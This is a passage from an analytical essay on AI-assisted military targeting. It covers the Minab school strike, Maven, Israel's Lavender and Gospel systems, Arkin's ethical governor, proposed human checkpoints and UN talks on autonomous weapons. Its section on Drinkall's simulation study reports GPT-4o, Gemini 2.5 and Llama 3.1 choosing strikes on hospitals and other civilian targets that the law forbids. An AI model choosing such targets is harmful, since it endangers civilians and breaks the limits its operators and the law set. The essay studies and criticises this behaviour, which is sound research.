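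Using Tomahawks removed another chance to call off the strike, because a Tomahawk, unlike a Reaper, has no crew to look at the target on arrival. According to Zakeri, there were small children in the yard, and a person watching live video might well have seen them. An ordinary conscience would have been enough to stop this strike, but the information that would have provoked a moral intuition never reached anyone who could act on it.

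### Blaming people and blaming pace

Albergotti argued in March that people were to blame, because human analysts had built the target list and failed to notice the school. He thought AI would probably not have made this error, because software is good at comparing images and searching public records. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told him that the right balance between humans and machines would be crucial in future training, but warned against "short-circuiting critical human review". Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, blamed the coordinates rather than the AI, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike.

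The error in the Minab school strike began with people, who misclassified the site, or failed to correct it, long before anyone loaded it into Maven. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the available reporting does not establish that an AI decided on its own to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans make the final decisions on what to strike and when.

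But knowing who introduced an error does not explain why later checks missed it. Officials told Bloomberg in September that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes the software, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The staff therefore seem to have trusted Maven to do a check that Palantir did not consider part of the software's job. They took the absence of a warning as reassurance, which is the error of omission that the aircraft experiment could not test.

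This finding appears to conflict with CNN's report that commanders ignored alerts. The alerts may have appeared in a different database, or the commanders who bypassed them may not have been the staff who relied on Maven. Only the full investigation is likely to settle this.

Haste is the other possible cause. The Trump administration ordered an overwhelming attack in the last days of February, which left less time to finalise the targets. Laurie Blank, a Pentagon special counsel under President Biden, told Bloomberg that haste was harder to excuse for targets planned in advance, particularly when a country starts the operation by choice. Her argument is strong, because the United States could have postponed some of its attacks on the first day of the war without leaving troops under fire.

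More time alone would not have been enough, because the database had been wrong since at least 2019, including years when nobody was in a hurry. Most likely, old human errors created the danger, haste kept people from removing it, and reliance on Maven made them less inclined to look for it. The software also contributed to the haste. Central Command could hardly have prepared so many strikes so quickly without it, but people chose to use the time it saved to hit more targets instead of checking each one for longer.

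### An investigation without a published report

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Within two weeks, officials told reporters that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a report in April.

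Central Command kept it. According to Cohen's sources, by early July nobody had asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the detailed study of the evidence that almost always follows a notable strike. One source attributed this to "damage control". A year earlier the agency had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the administration had later dismissed its director. Another official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace the agency's study, and that tracing failures going back years had caused the delay. That could explain the missing study, but it is a poor reason for letting only a handful of officers see what witnesses had said. Other commanders were still bombing Iran, and the information might have helped them avoid the same mistake.

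In September a fact-finding mission backed by the United Nations concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, as Article 57 requires, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which had received the report, as having achieved nothing for human rights.

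By October the Pentagon's investigation had been nearly complete for months. Officials told Bloomberg that the department intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress were considering bills to force its release. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item drawing on The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike were still undisclosed. Everything known about the causes therefore comes from leaks, and the officials behind them may be protecting their own part of the organisation.

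### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel has used AI to produce targets in Gaza on a large scale. One system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other sites to attack. Another, Lavender, rates people by their apparent links to Hamas, and at one stage it marked 37,000 people as potential targets. These details come largely from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the magazine +972, which published its account of Lavender in April 2024.

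One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. He felt he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, fifty targets would take him under 17 minutes, so he was probably not short of time unless he had many other duties. He seems to have stopped expecting a longer look to change his decision, and more time alone would not have fixed that.

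The Israeli military denied the account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. In December 2024, The Washington Post gave a different account from the magazine's. It reported that an analyst vetted the Gospel's recommendations and a senior officer added those that passed to the target list. It also described a long dispute inside the military over whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny.

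These accounts are partly compatible, because an army may require an independent examination and still have officers who complete it in 20 seconds. Neither one officer's description nor a written rule shows how closely officers usually examined targets. A log of when each officer opened and approved a file would help settle the question, but the Israeli military has not published one.

### Somalia before and after Maven

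Airwars tried to measure the effect of AI on civilians in Somalia, where the United States had been carrying out raids and drone strikes for over a decade. Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting, so outsiders can compare strikes before and after that date. Shabibi concluded in an investigation published in November 2026 that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI and that there is no evidence that AI reduced it.

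The increase cannot simply be attributed to Maven, because American policy changed at about the same time. In March 2017 Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. The United States carried out 48 strikes in the country in Barack Obama's eight years as president and 219 in Trump's first term, a rise from six a year to about 55, according to The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia*. More strikes would probably have increased total harm even if each had been as careful as before, and looser rules could also have made each strike more dangerous. A separate investigation using Airwars data, described in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, linked civilian casualties across four countries to the rules on who could authorise a strike and how much harm they could accept.

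The casualty data are also in dispute. In early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. Yet its internal documents, obtained by The Intercept (2020), listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alleging that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. Africa Command may have rejected some of those claims for good reason, but a comparison based on its public figures would include almost no civilian deaths.

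The most useful comparison would be between strikes that used Maven and similar strikes under the same rules that did not, but the military may be unable to make that comparison. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that computer vision had helped to find threats there. The Pentagon later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

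When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to his death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication anyone had used it in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those Moore had described. If the military keeps no record of which strikes used AI, it cannot know whether AI makes strikes more or less accurate. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

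Shabibi's evidence therefore casts doubt on claims that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, but it does not show that Maven made them more dangerous.

### What automation changes at each stopping point

Suppose that, in the invented case of the radio house, the staff who want to bomb it now use a system like Maven. They can nominate far more houses than before, but the board that considers them has the same number of members. An officer who would once have spent a morning on this file may now have twenty files to read in the same time. If the software proposed the house, she also has no analyst to ask why. Joseph Chapa, who reviewed the book on Reaper crews and has since left the military, told the same hearing that people can struggle to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation.

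Identification may improve, because the software can combine sources that nobody had time to compare. It could detect a new wall across the yard, for example. But putting everything on one map can make old information look current. A marker labelled "radio station" may look the same whether the last picture is from yesterday or from seven years ago. The software's confidence ratings can also be too high. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but rated its confidence at 90 per cent. An officer who saw only that rating would have had little reason to ask for another look.

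The collateral damage estimate depends on people as well as software. A program can search for nearby schools much faster than a specialist, but the Pentagon has lost many of the people who would question the result. In May 2026 its inspector general reviewed how the department was carrying out its policy on civilian harm. According to a Military Times report on the September hearing, the inspector general found that the department had lost or reassigned staff, ended funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm and let a senior steering committee stop meeting. Officials told Bloomberg that cuts of about 90 per cent had left fewer than 20 people doing this work across the department.

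These cuts were a political decision that software did not require, but they make over-reliance on it more dangerous. If a program replaces colleagues like the sergeant who spotted the toddler in the backpack, a headquarters may process as many targets as before with nobody whose job is to object.

An AI-drafted justification could save a judge advocate hours of routine work at the legal review, but it would also give her a finished argument for the strike before she had formed her own view. In the robot experiments, people usually deferred to the robot even when they had already formed a view.

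Commanders still approve strikes, but their approval may be weaker evidence of human control. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", because the person pressing it may lack the time, the information or the ability to challenge a recommendation. This was true of the officer who gave each target 20 seconds, but it is not true of every use of AI. A commander who strikes ten targets a day with Maven may have more time for each than her predecessor had, because the software has done the clerical work. The effect depends on whether she uses the saved time to review targets or to strike more of them.

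Of the points at which a strike can be stopped, the last look is the one automation changes least directly. A drone crew over the radio house can watch the street as before. But the last look is lost when there are too many targets, since no air force has enough crews to watch 1,000 closely in a day, and when missiles are used that nobody accompanies. The hearing opened with a case that shows what a last look can catch. In Kirkuk in 2004, an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He met one man's eyes, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison stopped because he was unsure of the facts, and the expression on the man's face would not have been in any database.

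Better detection can also lead to strikes that would not otherwise have happened. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was trained on the compound, and the people watching missed a vehicle driving nearby. The Maven software detected it, Shabibi writes, and the ground commander called in an attack. The commander needed to know who was in the vehicle, and detecting it did not establish that. A survivor said that he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Both friends were killed and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim.

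## Building a stop into automated targeting

In Barisha, software could detect a vehicle, but only a person could decide to spare the men in it. Some engineers have tried to build that kind of decision into the software. Officers and researchers have instead proposed procedures that set in advance who decides and when.

### The ethical governor

The best-known attempt to build a stop in software is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed in the late 2000s with US Army funding. A governor on a steam engine keeps it from running too fast, and Arkin wanted a component that would restrain an armed robot in the same way. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a version that ran in simulation.

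The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. It blocks every attack by default and then runs two checks. The first compares the situation with coded constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. These constraints include prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking a hospital, and obligations, such as an order to destroy enemy vehicles inside a marked zone. An attack passes this check if it breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it.

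The second check estimates the harm to civilians for each available combination of weapon and release position. The program looks for one that would destroy the target and keep the estimated harm below a limit, which is higher for more important targets. If it finds none, the weapon stays locked.

In one demonstration, a simulated drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack. Arkin based the scenario on a real event from July 2006, when an American drone filmed about 190 Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan. American forces held fire, reportedly because their rules protected cemeteries.

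An invented example shows where the method fails. The ceiling for striking a rocket launcher is two civilian deaths. The governor predicts six from a 500-pound bomb and one from a small missile, so it blocks the bomb and permits the missile. A child then walks up to the launcher. The prediction for the missile rises to two, which is within the ceiling, so the governor still permits it. The colonel watching the radio house might refuse, even though her superiors had approved the toll.

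A programmer could add a rule against killing children, but the enemy could then protect any launcher by keeping a child beside it. The programmer would have to write exceptions, and the governor can apply only those that somebody thought of. It cannot represent the judgement that a particular killing is wrong even though every rule permits it.

A governor also depends on the labels it receives. A ban on attacking schools doesn't protect a school that the database lists as a Revolutionary Guard facility, so a governor using the American file on Minab would probably have allowed the missile strike.

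Arkin supported the idea because he thought a robot might break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, since it has no fear or anger and is not prone to the "scenario fulfillment" that investigators suspected on the Vincennes. He has a point about that ship, since a program reading its data would not have mistaken a climbing aircraft for a descending one. But the program would also have received the label "unknown assumed enemy" from a standing order, and a governor would have treated that label as correct.

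### Language models without a governor

Developers train language models to avoid harmful answers, but this training does not produce a list of prohibitions that an officer could read. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested what targets three general-purpose models would choose in a simulated war: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. All three companies had contracts with the Pentagon.

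In each simulation, one model played all six anonymous countries in an air war set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. On each of 14 turns, every country chose three actions from a menu of 30 and explained its reasoning. Each new turn began with a summary of what every country had chosen on the last. Half the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians, and five on purely civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. The rest included messages to other countries and ways to calm the crisis, so no country had to strike anything. Each model ran through 30 simulations.

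Drinkall gave every dual-use and civilian target a predicted number of civilian casualties, which was the average from three real attacks on similar targets in the past ten years. The predictions ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area, with 210 for a hospital.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Predicted casualties per strike, turns 1–4 | Predicted casualties per strike, turns 10–14 |
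|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | 67% | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about 33% | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | 17% | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

The casualty columns cover only strikes on dual-use and civilian targets. All three models sometimes chose civilian targets, which the law forbids outright. Dual-use strikes can be lawful if they pass the proportionality test, and the models did not differ reliably in how many of these strikes they chose. Llama 3.1 was more likely than the other two to hit a civilian target at least once in a simulation. The region made little difference to strikes on civilian targets.

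Civilian strikes were a small share of the models' actions. Llama 3.1 picked a civilian target in about 1.4 per cent of the 252 choices (six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns).

The civilian strikes were also concentrated in certain simulations. Multiplying the averages by 30 gives about 104 civilian strikes by Llama 3.1 in 20 simulations, 45 by GPT-4o in roughly 10, and 27 by Gemini 2.5 in 5. Each model therefore averaged about five in the simulations where it made any. The models seem to have differed mainly in how often they began attacking civilian targets, and much less in how many such attacks they made once they had begun. One country's attack on a city may have prompted others to retaliate in kind, although Drinkall did not test this. If so, a person who stopped the first such strike might prevent several more.

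Predicted harm per strike also rose as the war went on, from 16.5 casualties in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, averaged over the three models. An officer who checked a model's early recommendations closely and then relaxed would have given less scrutiny to the later strikes, when predicted harm was higher on average.

The results are weaker evidence about real commands than the totals make them appear. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may encourage striking, and the casualty values are rough. No human players faced the same menu, so nobody knows how often officers would have chosen the hospital. The simulations also did not test halts, because no country had to reconsider an approved strike after something changed.

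A crude governor would have prevented all of these civilian strikes, because the menu correctly labelled the hospital as a hospital. The American cut-off of thirty from 2003 would also have prevented them if the higher authority had refused approval, since the lowest value for any civilian target was 64. Such rules are a good defence against software that proposes an openly unlawful target, but not when a target is mislabelled.

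All three models are now out of date. Meta introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 to succeed its Llama models, and in September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Armed forces may also use adapted versions, such as Defense Llama, which the contractor Scale AI built from Llama 3 for military planning. Newer or adapted models could be more or less careful, and only new simulations could show which.

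### A child in the convoy

An invented case helps compare the procedural proposals. At 9.00 a brigade commander approves an attack on three trucks carrying rockets along a valley road. An armed drone that can find and attack the trucks by itself takes off at 9.05 and is due to reach them at 9.20. At 9.12 the trucks stop at a farm, and a child climbs into the second one. An operator who is watching the video and has a working radio link can break off the attack, as Reaper crews do. If nobody is watching, or the enemy is jamming the link, the drone may still attack.

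*The Hour That Worked*, a 2026 commentary by Burak Oktenli for the British defence think tank RUSI, proposes making the main decisions before take-off. Like CNA, Oktenli wants people to exercise judgement when they have time for it. His model is the American attack on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Planners had matched the bombs to their targets long before seven B-2 bombers left Missouri, so the crews had little left to decide. He wants NATO to require a checkpoint before any strike, open to inspection by others, where someone confirms that the data are current.

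In the convoy case, the planners and the commander could use the intelligence file to decide whether to stop the attack, until they approved it at 9.00. An allied officer could also stop it before then with a "red card", the right of a contributing country to refuse a strike that breaks its national rules. Oktenli warns that this right becomes worthless if software shortens the review to seconds. But even an unhurried review at 9.00 would not reveal a child who gets into the truck at 9.12.

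His proposal suits Minab much better, because the school had been there for years. He argues that no step in the process required anyone to ask whether the old data was still accurate. CNN reported that commanders bypassed alerts, which suggests a different failure. A check is ineffective if commanders can skip it to save time. The database would have to withhold a target automatically once its information expired, and a senior officer would have to sign any exception.

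Oktenli concedes that a few nuclear sites watched for years are easier to strike accurately than a thousand targets, and that most combat can't be scripted. But he argues that an operation at any speed can include one point of inspection. That is reasonable for fixed targets. With a rocket convoy found twenty minutes ago, though, each extra check gives the convoy more time to disappear, and a commander whose troops are within range of the rockets may decide that the delay is too dangerous.

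In Ukraine, jamming regularly cuts the link between drones and their operators in a belt about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, argues that approval of each attack can no longer be the main safeguard under such conditions. He also thinks that officers who approve machine-generated targets in seconds are only signing off on the machine's judgement.

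Carey would have commanders divide the map into cells instead. They would classify the risk in each cell and set a temporary ceiling on how much a drone may do there without a person. Each type of drone would have a certified rating, and only those with higher ratings could choose targets near a hospital. The drone would carry the map and a clock, so it could stay within the limits without radio contact. When it crossed a boundary or its time ran out, it would switch to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded a new designation. Navigation drifts when the enemy jams satellite signals, so a drone whose position was too uncertain would not qualify to operate alone in the cell.

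Suppose the commander has classified the valley as free of civilians from 9.00 to 10.00. She can narrow or withdraw that classification until take-off, based on what her staff know about the valley. If the enemy jams the link after take-off, she can no longer change it, and the drone attacks the truck with the child inside. If the trucks have already driven into a cell containing a village, the drone may hold fire because of the village, but not because of the child.

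A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can reach the valley from 40 kilometres away before an hour-long window closes. A ten-minute window reduces that to under seven kilometres, but the commander must then renew the designation six times an hour, which requires the radio link that Carey expects her to lose. Minefields, which Carey counts among the precedents for his scheme, are a worrying example because a mine can kill a child who walks in long after soldiers mapped the field.

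Carey acknowledges that the hardest part is keeping the designations accurate as a battle moves. His scheme is more convincing as a way to establish responsibility afterwards. Investigators could find out who had declared the valley empty, when, and on what evidence, which nobody outside the Pentagon can yet do for Minab.

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, also places the decision before launch but focuses on who makes it. Deveraux complains that Directive 3000.09 explains how to get an autonomous weapon approved for development but gives little guidance on using one. Under his framework, operators would have to pass a course with simulated missions and earn a formal qualification. Policy would name the level of command that may release each weapon. A division or a joint task force might control weapons sent deep into enemy territory, while a brigade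 or battalion could release less controversial ones. Deveraux warns that keeping this authority too high would make the weapons of little use in battle.

Staff would also complete a checklist covering the flight path, the area of attack, the permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. Deveraux considers the requirement for human judgement satisfied if qualified staff have planned a lawful attack in this way, regardless of what an operator can do after launch.

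The brigade commander would therefore have until 9.05 to refuse the attack on the convoy, with a qualified operator's advice and the completed checklist to guide her. She would know nothing about the child by then. Two of the possible restrictions could still save the child. Deveraux suggests, for example, that the Pentagon might forbid autonomous attacks on wheeled military vehicles that look like civilian ones. The commander would then have to send a crewed aircraft or a remotely piloted drone, and somebody might see the child through its camera. Deveraux would leave most such limits to commanders, because sweeping ones would make the weapons less useful.

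The other restriction is a limit on how long the drone may go without human contact. If the limit is five minutes and the jamming starts at 9.06, the drone turns back at 9.11, before the child has got into the truck. The enemy would soon learn that a jammer stops any attack, whether or not the attack is sound. Deveraux notes that the existing directive's rule on breaking off unfinished attacks already burdens units with poor communications.

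His checklist could also become a formality. An officer with forty attacks to plan might copy most of the answers from the previous form, much as the Israeli officer spent 20 seconds on each target. Training might help her recognise a bad answer, but only if she has time to read it.

If the link is down, only a check on board the drone could respond to the child at 9.20. The designers could combine Carey's map with something like Arkin's governor and forbid an attack whenever the software recognises a civilian on camera. To spot the child, the software would have to make out a small figure through a dusty windscreen. If the designers made it hold fire at the faintest sign of a child, it would spare more children but also abandon more justified attacks.

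### A pause after the harm

Brian Hudson proposes a stop that would take effect only after a strike had gravely harmed civilians. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), he borrows the idea of an error budget from software engineering. When an online service fails more often than its managers have agreed to tolerate, they stop releasing new versions until they have understood and fixed the problem. Hudson wants Congress to require something similar of the Pentagon. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of the system's part in the strike.

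In the convoy case, the law would stop later attacks, based on evidence from this one, until reviewers had found the fault. It would not give anyone new power to stop the drone before it fires. Its effect would depend largely on who decides whether the evidence is credible and on how many deaths count as grave, since the death of one child in a truck might not qualify.

Minab would surely have qualified. A suspension limited to fixed targets with old files could have begun within days, and commanders could have kept using the software against newly found missile launchers.

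The obvious military objection to a pause is that it would slow operations. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to Hudson, so suspending it entirely would have slowed the whole campaign. An enemy could also exploit a rule requiring a pause by placing launchers beside schools or inventing deaths. Limiting the pause to comparable missions reduces the military disadvantage but doesn't remove it.

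The rule could also fail by never taking effect. The Pentagon controls most of the evidence about its own strikes, including the unpublished report on Minab. If a finding of grave harm automatically took away a tool commanders relied on, they would have another reason to delay the finding. Congress could reduce this problem by allowing the pause to start on outside evidence, such as a list of victims whose names others can check.

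A House committee's defence bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development and recommendations to attack. Hudson calls this a start, but the bill contains no automatic pause.

### What the UN conference decided

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a report on the elements of a possible agreement. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the report, and the final version leaves out predictability,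 reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations. The remaining text covers strikes that break humanitarian law and has little bearing on a lawful strike that an officer believes is wrong.

The experts described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and attack a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts covered only components functionally integrated with the weapon. The new wording requires only that the components and the weapon operate together, so it might include a distant sensor or a program that analyses its data. It still seems to exclude a system like Maven when a person approves each strike, even after only a brief review.

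The convention's review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without adopting a binding rule on human control. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible.

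Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. By Human Rights Watch's count in September, 70 members of the convention, a majority, supported negotiating binding rules. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. In a statement quoted in Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, it noted that it had urged states for years to ensure "that humans retain control over the use of force".

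A binding agreement could still be years away. Until then, the duty to call off the attack on the convoy comes from Article 57 and customary law. That duty protects the child only if someone who can still stop the drone learns that the child is there.

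## Arguments for and against relying on moral intuition

Article 57 protects the child in the convoy only if killing her would be excessive. If the rockets are valuable enough, the attack may be lawful, and then it will go ahead unless someone thinks it is wrong and stops it. Lawyers, ethicists and officers disagree about whether armed forces should rely on people to stop lawful attacks they think are wrong. Most of them are arguing about autonomous weapons, but some of their arguments also apply to decision-support systems.

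### What emotion notices

Joanna Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, defends emotion as a source of good judgement. No rule can list every fact that matters in a strike, and empathy and caution help people notice details that the rules leave out. A force that takes emotion out of its decisions will therefore overlook some good reasons to hold fire. In the invented case of the radio house, no targeting rule mentions bedding, but the colonel sees a child carrying a pillow and realises that a family means to sleep there that night.

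However, emotion can also draw attention to reasons to shoot. A frightened soldier may notice the hand in the pocket but miss the school satchel. According to research Chapa cited, drone crews felt most connected to friendly troops, which could make them quicker to fire.

Wilson, a lecturer in law at the University of the West of Scotland, accepts that emotions can lead to revenge killings and cruelty. She answers that AI is arguably no more predictable than people, because even experts can rarely explain why a complex system behaves as it does. This answer is incomplete, since the faults of machines are no reason to trust angry people. She would need to show that emotion prevents more wrongful deaths than it causes, and she offers no evidence of this. Her argument better supports pairing the software with a person who can react. That is close to her own position, since she does not oppose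 all military AI but would limit it to supporting human decisions.

### A skill that weakens without use

John Ringquist and David Thompson, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, are more worried about what software does to the person using it. Their *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026) starts from Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to work out what one ought to do in a particular situation. People acquire it by practice, much as they learn a craft. An officer who keeps accepting a machine's recommendations is not practising her own judgement, so it will weaken, even if every recommendation is better than the one she would have made herself. Ringquist and Thompson call this moral deskilling.

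Unlike most criticism of military AI, this argument applies even if the software works well. It also has a practical side, since commanders will sometimes lose access to their software and have to plan without it. An officer who has spent five years approving its proposals may find that hard.

The weakness of the deskilling argument is that nobody has shown how much automation erodes commanders' moral judgement. Ringquist and Thompson argue from Aristotle and do not measure deskilling in commanders. They describe Israel's use of AI in Gaza but decline to say whether it weakened anyone's judgement there. An army could test the idea by training one group of staff officers with the software for a year and a similar group without it. Both groups would then plan the same strikes on paper, and examiners would compare which risks to civilians each group noticed.

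Practice does not always improve people. Aristotle wrote that men become bad builders by building badly. Similarly, an officer who approved strikes in a hurry before the software arrived may have formed a habit of deciding hastily. People also need feedback to improve, and a commander who halts a strike seldom learns whether she was right. The skill that software threatens to erode may therefore already have been weaker than Ringquist and Thompson assume.

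Their remedy is sensible even if the effect turns out to be small. They want officers to learn staff work both with and without AI, and to train against over-reliance on it. They also think an officer who routinely ignores a useful tool lacks prudence.

### Can anyone calculate proportionality?

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that a commander's judgement of proportionality depends on context and on moral and legal reasoning, so it cannot be reduced to arithmetic. But decision-support systems present parts of it as numbers, which busy people may treat as the answer. Commanders may therefore approve attacks they would have refused if they had thought them through.

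Software can estimate the expected number of civilian deaths from a strike, and it might be able to rank targets by military advantage. But somebody has to decide how much military advantage justifies each expected death, because the law does not specify how much is enough.

Even *D* leaves out things a commander would want to know. For example, one attack might be almost certain to kill two people, while another has a 95 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 5 per cent chance of killing forty, because a wedding party may be in the building. The expected toll is two in both cases, below a casualty cut-off value of five, but a commander could reasonably approve one attack and refuse the other.

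Dorsey also warns of anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first number they hear. If the software's estimate is two deaths and a family of five then moves in next door, the colonel may raise her estimate to three or four when she should raise it to seven. As an extreme case, Dorsey quotes an anonymous Israeli operator who told *+972* that his side could, without special permission, kill 20 civilians to bomb anyone who had recently worn a Hamas uniform, and that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist".

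Defenders of numbers can answer that people chose the figure of 20. If the operator's account is right, the number reflected how little weight his superiors gave to civilians, and they could have been just as careless without it. Numbers also make disagreements easier to see. Zinni's estimate for Kandahar was double the Joint Staff's, and if both had written "heavy casualties", the principals might not have noticed the difference.

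Arithmetic can also reveal inconsistency. If a commander accepts five deaths to destroy a radio house, then refuses three to destroy a more valuable rocket launcher, she has used two different values of *k*. She may have a good reason, such as children at the second site, but a reviewer can now ask for it.

People can, and probably should, calculate parts of proportionality, but the calculation cannot determine what counts as excessive. Dorsey herself accepts that decision-support systems can sometimes help to protect civilians. Before seeing the estimate, a commander could write down the highest toll she would accept, to limit anchoring. The robot experiments suggest that this would only partly work.

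### Mercy that the law does not require

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue for human choice in *Programmed to Obey*, even assuming that autonomous weapons can follow the law as well as soldiers or better. The law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to, and soldiers sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill. A weapon that attacks every lawful target it finds would not spare them. An army using such weapons could therefore obey the law perfectly and still show less mercy than it did before.

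The best-known example in favour of relying on moral intuition comes from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He wrote that he had come to shoot at Fascists, but a man holding up his trousers "is visibly a fellow-creature". The philosopher Michael Walzer collected this story and several like it in *Just and Unjust Wars*.

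Besides compassion, Shany and Shereshevsky appeal to a soldier's freedom to refuse, which they think has value even when the soldier acts on a whim and cannot explain it. While a person is in control, both sides can believe that the outcome is still open. They argue that using an autonomous weapon settles the outcome in advance, and that this offends human dignity.

The claim that automated weapons take away a target's hope of mercy is doubtful. A family asleep in a house does not know whether a person or a program is guiding the missile, so their hopes are the same either way. If only belief mattered, an army could preserve that hope by lying about its weapons. The argument depends on a real chance that somebody will hold fire, which varies greatly. It was high for the running man whom Orwell chose not to shoot, and is close to zero for people twenty kilometres from a gunner who cannot see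 them.

Designers could also build some restraint into the weapon. A commander can refuse to send it, or set it limits much stricter than the law, as Arkin's ethical governor allowed. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a weapon able to hold back as people do would weaken their argument, but they see little sign that states plan to build one. They also accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh the value of choice.

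They conclude that their argument mostly does not apply to decision-support systems, because an officer who follows the software's advice could have refused, and deciding to defer is itself a choice. They point out that courts hold soldiers responsible for crimes committed under heavy pressure, so the law already treats a constrained choice as a choice.

It is hard to accept this view's implication that the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target kept the freedom that matters. His formal power to refuse may be enough to justify blaming him afterwards, but it does little to protect the people in the building if he never learns anything that might make him refuse.

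### Heller's objection

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at Copenhagen, argued that critics compare autonomous weapons with idealised soldiers who see accurately, reason well, control their anger and act on their conclusions. He thinks the fair comparison is with real soldiers, who are tired, frightened and biased, and he expects machines to follow the law better than they do. Applied to moral intuition, his point is that fear, revenge and prejudice also produce quick judgements without reasoning, so an army that encourages soldiers to trust their pity cannot expect them to ignore these other impulses.

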